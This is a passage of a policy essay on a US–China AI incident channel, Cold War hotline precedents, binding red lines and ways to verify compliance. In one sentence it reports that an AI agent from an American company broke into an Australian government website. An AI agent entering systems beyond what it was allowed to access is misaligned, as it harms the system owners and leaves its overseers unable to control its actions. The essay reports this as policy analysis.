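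The United States and China must also be willing to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Chinese officials may use silence to show displeasure, which Americans may read as a sign of guilt. Regular test calls would help, because a missed one would reveal a fault before a crisis.

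If AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure, it is "unclear" how either government would reassure the other that it had not ordered the attack, according to the researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times. A denial alone would prove little, because a guilty government would deny it too.

A worked example shows how little. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that China ordered the hospital attack. An innocent government would always deny it, and a guilty one would do so 90 per cent of the time. After a bare denial, the chance of guilt is

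(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 28 per cent.

Now suppose an innocent government would hand over the server records within a day 80 per cent of the time, but a guilty one only 10 per cent of the time. The chance of guilt falls to about 5 per cent if the records arrive by then and rises to about 66 per cent if they do not. These figures are invented, but they show why the channel needs an agreed kind of evidence as well as a phone number. Such an agreement also carries a risk, because an innocent government whose police are slow, or whose spies refuse to release the records, would look guiltier than if nobody had expected anything.

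Good evidence could include payment records for the servers, copies of the attackers' software and, if the gang used a closed model, the developer's record of the gang's requests. The developer has no such record when attackers run an open-weight model themselves. Sharing any of this evidence may reveal something the sender would rather hide, such as how its security services watch a network. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

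The channel would achieve much less in cases of state espionage, such as the campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese group in 2025. If Anthropic was right, there was no misunderstanding to correct. The United States could have used a channel to protest, and China would have denied involvement.

### What Cold War experience suggests

The American–Soviet hotline of 1963 is the usual model for such a channel. The two governments set it up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. War on the Rocks places it among a series of confidence-building measures:

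- In 1972 the two countries agreed on ways to reduce the risk of crises at sea.
- In 1975 European states, the United States and Canada adopted the Helsinki Final Act, and later agreements expanded its confidence-building measures.
- In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose work they extended to cyber crises in 2013.

When the superpowers used the hotline during the wars of 1967 and 1973, each needed to know that the other was not about to attack it, and a message could supply that information. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, but the American government believed that Putin himself was responsible. The hospital case resembles the earlier exchanges, while state espionage resembles the 2016 warning.

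Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks argues that such a departure can be an early warning. If a country stopped answering on a channel for discussing AI, that would be a similar warning, but only if both countries had been using it regularly.

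There is already some evidence that AI could cause the kind of mistake leaders built the hotline to address. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report produced by AI brought the two countries close to war in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran. A forger could cause a similar crisis on purpose. In either case, a quick call could help because the government that supposedly gave an order can deny it and point to forces that have not moved.

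The comparison fails because governments don't command the criminals who might misuse AI. A Soviet captain took orders from Moscow, so a promise by the Soviet government could change how he behaved. The Chinese and American governments can promise to investigate a criminal who uses a downloaded model, but they can't promise that he will stop, since he acts on his own.

Governments also knew more about their own weapons than they know about AI, because companies hold much of the evidence of misuse. OpenAI told Australia about a break-in by its own agent about four weeks after its security team had documented it. Even if governments can contact each other instantly, their warnings can be weeks late when a company is slow to report.

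Naval incidents are also easier to identify than AI-enabled attacks. When two warships nearly collide, both crews know that it happened and which countries the ships belong to. The victim of an AI-enabled attack may see only a server address, which doesn't identify the attacker because servers can be rented. States could use the hotline to discuss an event they agreed had happened, but on an AI channel they often have to argue first about what happened.

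The Soviet and American governments also accepted these measures after a crisis that frightened both. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. He wants governments to "do this homework before paying a terrible price". Joint exercises based on a hospital attack or a forged order would be an inexpensive way to begin.

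### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules argue that voluntary arrangements fail when they are needed. A government can drop a dialogue after an election, as the Trump administration did in 2025, and a company can drop a promise when competitors get ahead of it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause. When one country allows the release of a dangerous open-weight model, every other country faces the consequences. They add that if all the main developers faced the same rule, none would lose business by obeying it.

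Scientists from both countries have already proposed specific prohibitions. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other Western and Chinese researchers called for red lines against AI systems that could substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. At the UN in September 2025, Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The G7, New Delhi and US–China texts of 2026 contain no red lines.

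A breach of a prohibition is easier to recognise than a breach of a general duty to be safe, but a prohibition is still difficult to draft. A model that explains how viruses spread helps doctors and, to some extent, attackers, so the text would need a measure of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and an agreed test for it. The word "substantially" leaves that amount undefined, as "meaningfully" did in the Seoul ministers' statement.

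Binding rules would not last forever. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Its detailed terms allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. This suggests that legal force and good verification can't preserve an agreement once governments stop wanting it.

### Could anyone check compliance?

Verification depends heavily on what the rule forbids.

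| Possible rule | What a rival could check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, power or water | The damage and some technical traces | Who ordered the attack |
| No models that help people make biological weapons | The answers of models it can use | Unreleased models and secret state work |
| Testing and safeguards before release | Released models, by attacking their safeguards | Models that a company uses only internally |
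| Limits on very large training runs | Chip sales, power use and, with permission, data centres | Smaller or scattered runs |

Large training runs are the easiest to find. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would reach it in about 29 days. The cluster would use well over 100 megawatts of electricity, so a rival could use satellites to look for the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips with sales records and ask what the cluster had been computing.

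Verification could cover how companies build and release models, but not what most people do with them. A single server can run many open-weight models, and it looks the same whether its owner is writing advertisements or attacking a bank. The training-compute threshold would also become less effective over time, as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

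Checking released models is less intrusive than visiting data centres. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, as NIST's AI institute did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. China can't do the same with the best American models, because their weights are secret and their developers do not offer them in China. An agreement based on testing would therefore require more of the United States, which would have to provide access to its developers' weights, while China's leading developers often publish theirs anyway.

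The two sides could also dispute the results, since even friendly institutes got different scores from the same model in the Network's first joint exercise. Allies can treat such a gap as a research problem, but under a treaty between rivals, the country whose model failed would accuse the other of choosing the wrong settings. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on the test, the software and the amount of effort before testing began.

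A deeper obstacle, according to War on the Rocks, is that states may be unwilling to disclose their capabilities. An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a model can't attack power grids may also learn how to build a better model. Neutral inspectors or sealed testing computers could reduce this risk, but both governments would have to trust the equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly for similar reasons.

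### Why the governments hold back

James Lewis, the technology policy specialist who doubts the need for a new agreement on AI and biological weapons, says negotiations can succeed only if the parties share a sense of threat, agree that they have to address it, and are few in number.

The first condition holds only in part. In 2024 Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem, and two years later Mythos worried both governments. But each still sees the other as a large part of the threat. On the day he announced the understanding about military AI, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

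They disagree more about what to do. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". After the September agreement, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Joint guardrails between two governments could be compatible with this position, since no international body would run them, but a treaty with its own inspectorate would not be.

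American politics could change, though not quickly. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so even a president who wanted one would have to win over many opponents.

The condition that few parties be involved is the easiest to meet, at least for building models, since the United States and China hold roughly 90 per cent of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers. Misuse involves many more parties because attackers, servers and victims can be anywhere, and a third country could host an open-weight model that both governments had forbidden.

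China presents itself as more willing to regulate. It favours a large role for the UN, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control. However, supporting a new organisation is easier than accepting limits, and China has not shown that it would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

China's nuclear policy suggests that it might object to an agreement freezing AI at present levels. It refuses to join talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, and an AI freeze would likewise preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes a freeze unattractive. He told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most that the United States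 and China could agree on.

US chip controls add to the suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The US government sees the restriction as a security measure, but Chinese officials see it as evidence for the view Sullivan described, that American talk of risk is a way to hold China back.

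These objections apply much more to limits on capability than to rules against misuse by private groups. If both countries stop a gang of extortionists, neither gains an advantage over the other. According to Xinhua, Xi said in Shenzhen that their cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced good results and could go further. Some fraud now involves AI, and police in both countries could share evidence about it without first settling who leads in AI.

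### What other countries want

A channel between the United States and China leaves out most of the likely victims. The intruders who used ARTEX stole data from South Korean financial institutions, and an American company's agent entered an Australian government website. Neither South Korea nor Australia has a right to hear what the United States and China tell each other.

Smaller states benefit if the channel between the two powers prevents a war, but they lose if the two governments treat it as a substitute for wider rules or agree on guardrails that suit their own companies. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said of the Shenzhen declaration's attack on international courts that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". Officials in many countries have the same fear about AI.

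The EU already has binding rules that apply to foreign developers in its market. Britain plans to push for international safeguards when it leads the G20 in 2027, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres made red lines for AI one of his priorities at the Geneva dialogue. Many developing countries, wary of another two-tier treaty, would want any agreement to include access to AI. That demand makes negotiation harder, but without such access many countries would have little reason to join.

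The two powers could help other countries without admitting them to the channel. If one warned the other about a tool that criminals were using, either government could send a shorter version to the contacts in the UN's cyber directory, leaving out the source but keeping the details a hospital elsewhere would need to block the attack.

### Trust, verification and self-interest

| Measure | What it mostly depends on | Reason |
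|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, DNA screening and faster repairs at home | Self-interest | They protect the country that adopts them, whatever its rival does |
| Warning a rival about an accident or a gang | Self-interest | The sender avoids blame and possible retaliation |
| Exchanging basic test methods | Self-interest | Both can test better without revealing their results |
| Believing a denial | Trust, or evidence that replaces it | A guilty government would deny it too |
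| Human control of military AI | Trust | Outsiders can't see how a command system reaches a decision |
| A ban on AI-enabled attacks on civilian infrastructure | Trust and partial verification | The damage is visible but the culprit may not be |
| Limits on training or releasing models | Verification | A secret breach could bring a large advantage |

A government may fail to adopt a measure even when it serves the country's own interests. DNA screening costs suppliers money, and an official who reports an accident may damage their career. But a government that neglects these measures mainly harms its own people, so its rival does not need inspectors to make it act.

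Promises that rest on trust can still be useful for a time. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies for commercial advantage. Security firms reported fewer such Chinese intrusions afterwards, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Nobody could prove how much of the decline the agreement had caused. A ban on AI-enabled attacks on hospitals would probably have a similar weakness, though it would give other states a clear standard for condemning a breach.

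The incident channel is the best place to start, because it needs the least trust and would be useful even if the rivalry worsened. Without a treaty, the two governments could define an incident by the harm it causes, name a duty officer in each capital and rehearse with an invented attack. They could then agree on test methods, beginning with those the Network has already published. Limits on models should wait until the two countries have tried verification on a small scale, for example by jointly testing an open-weight model that both can download.
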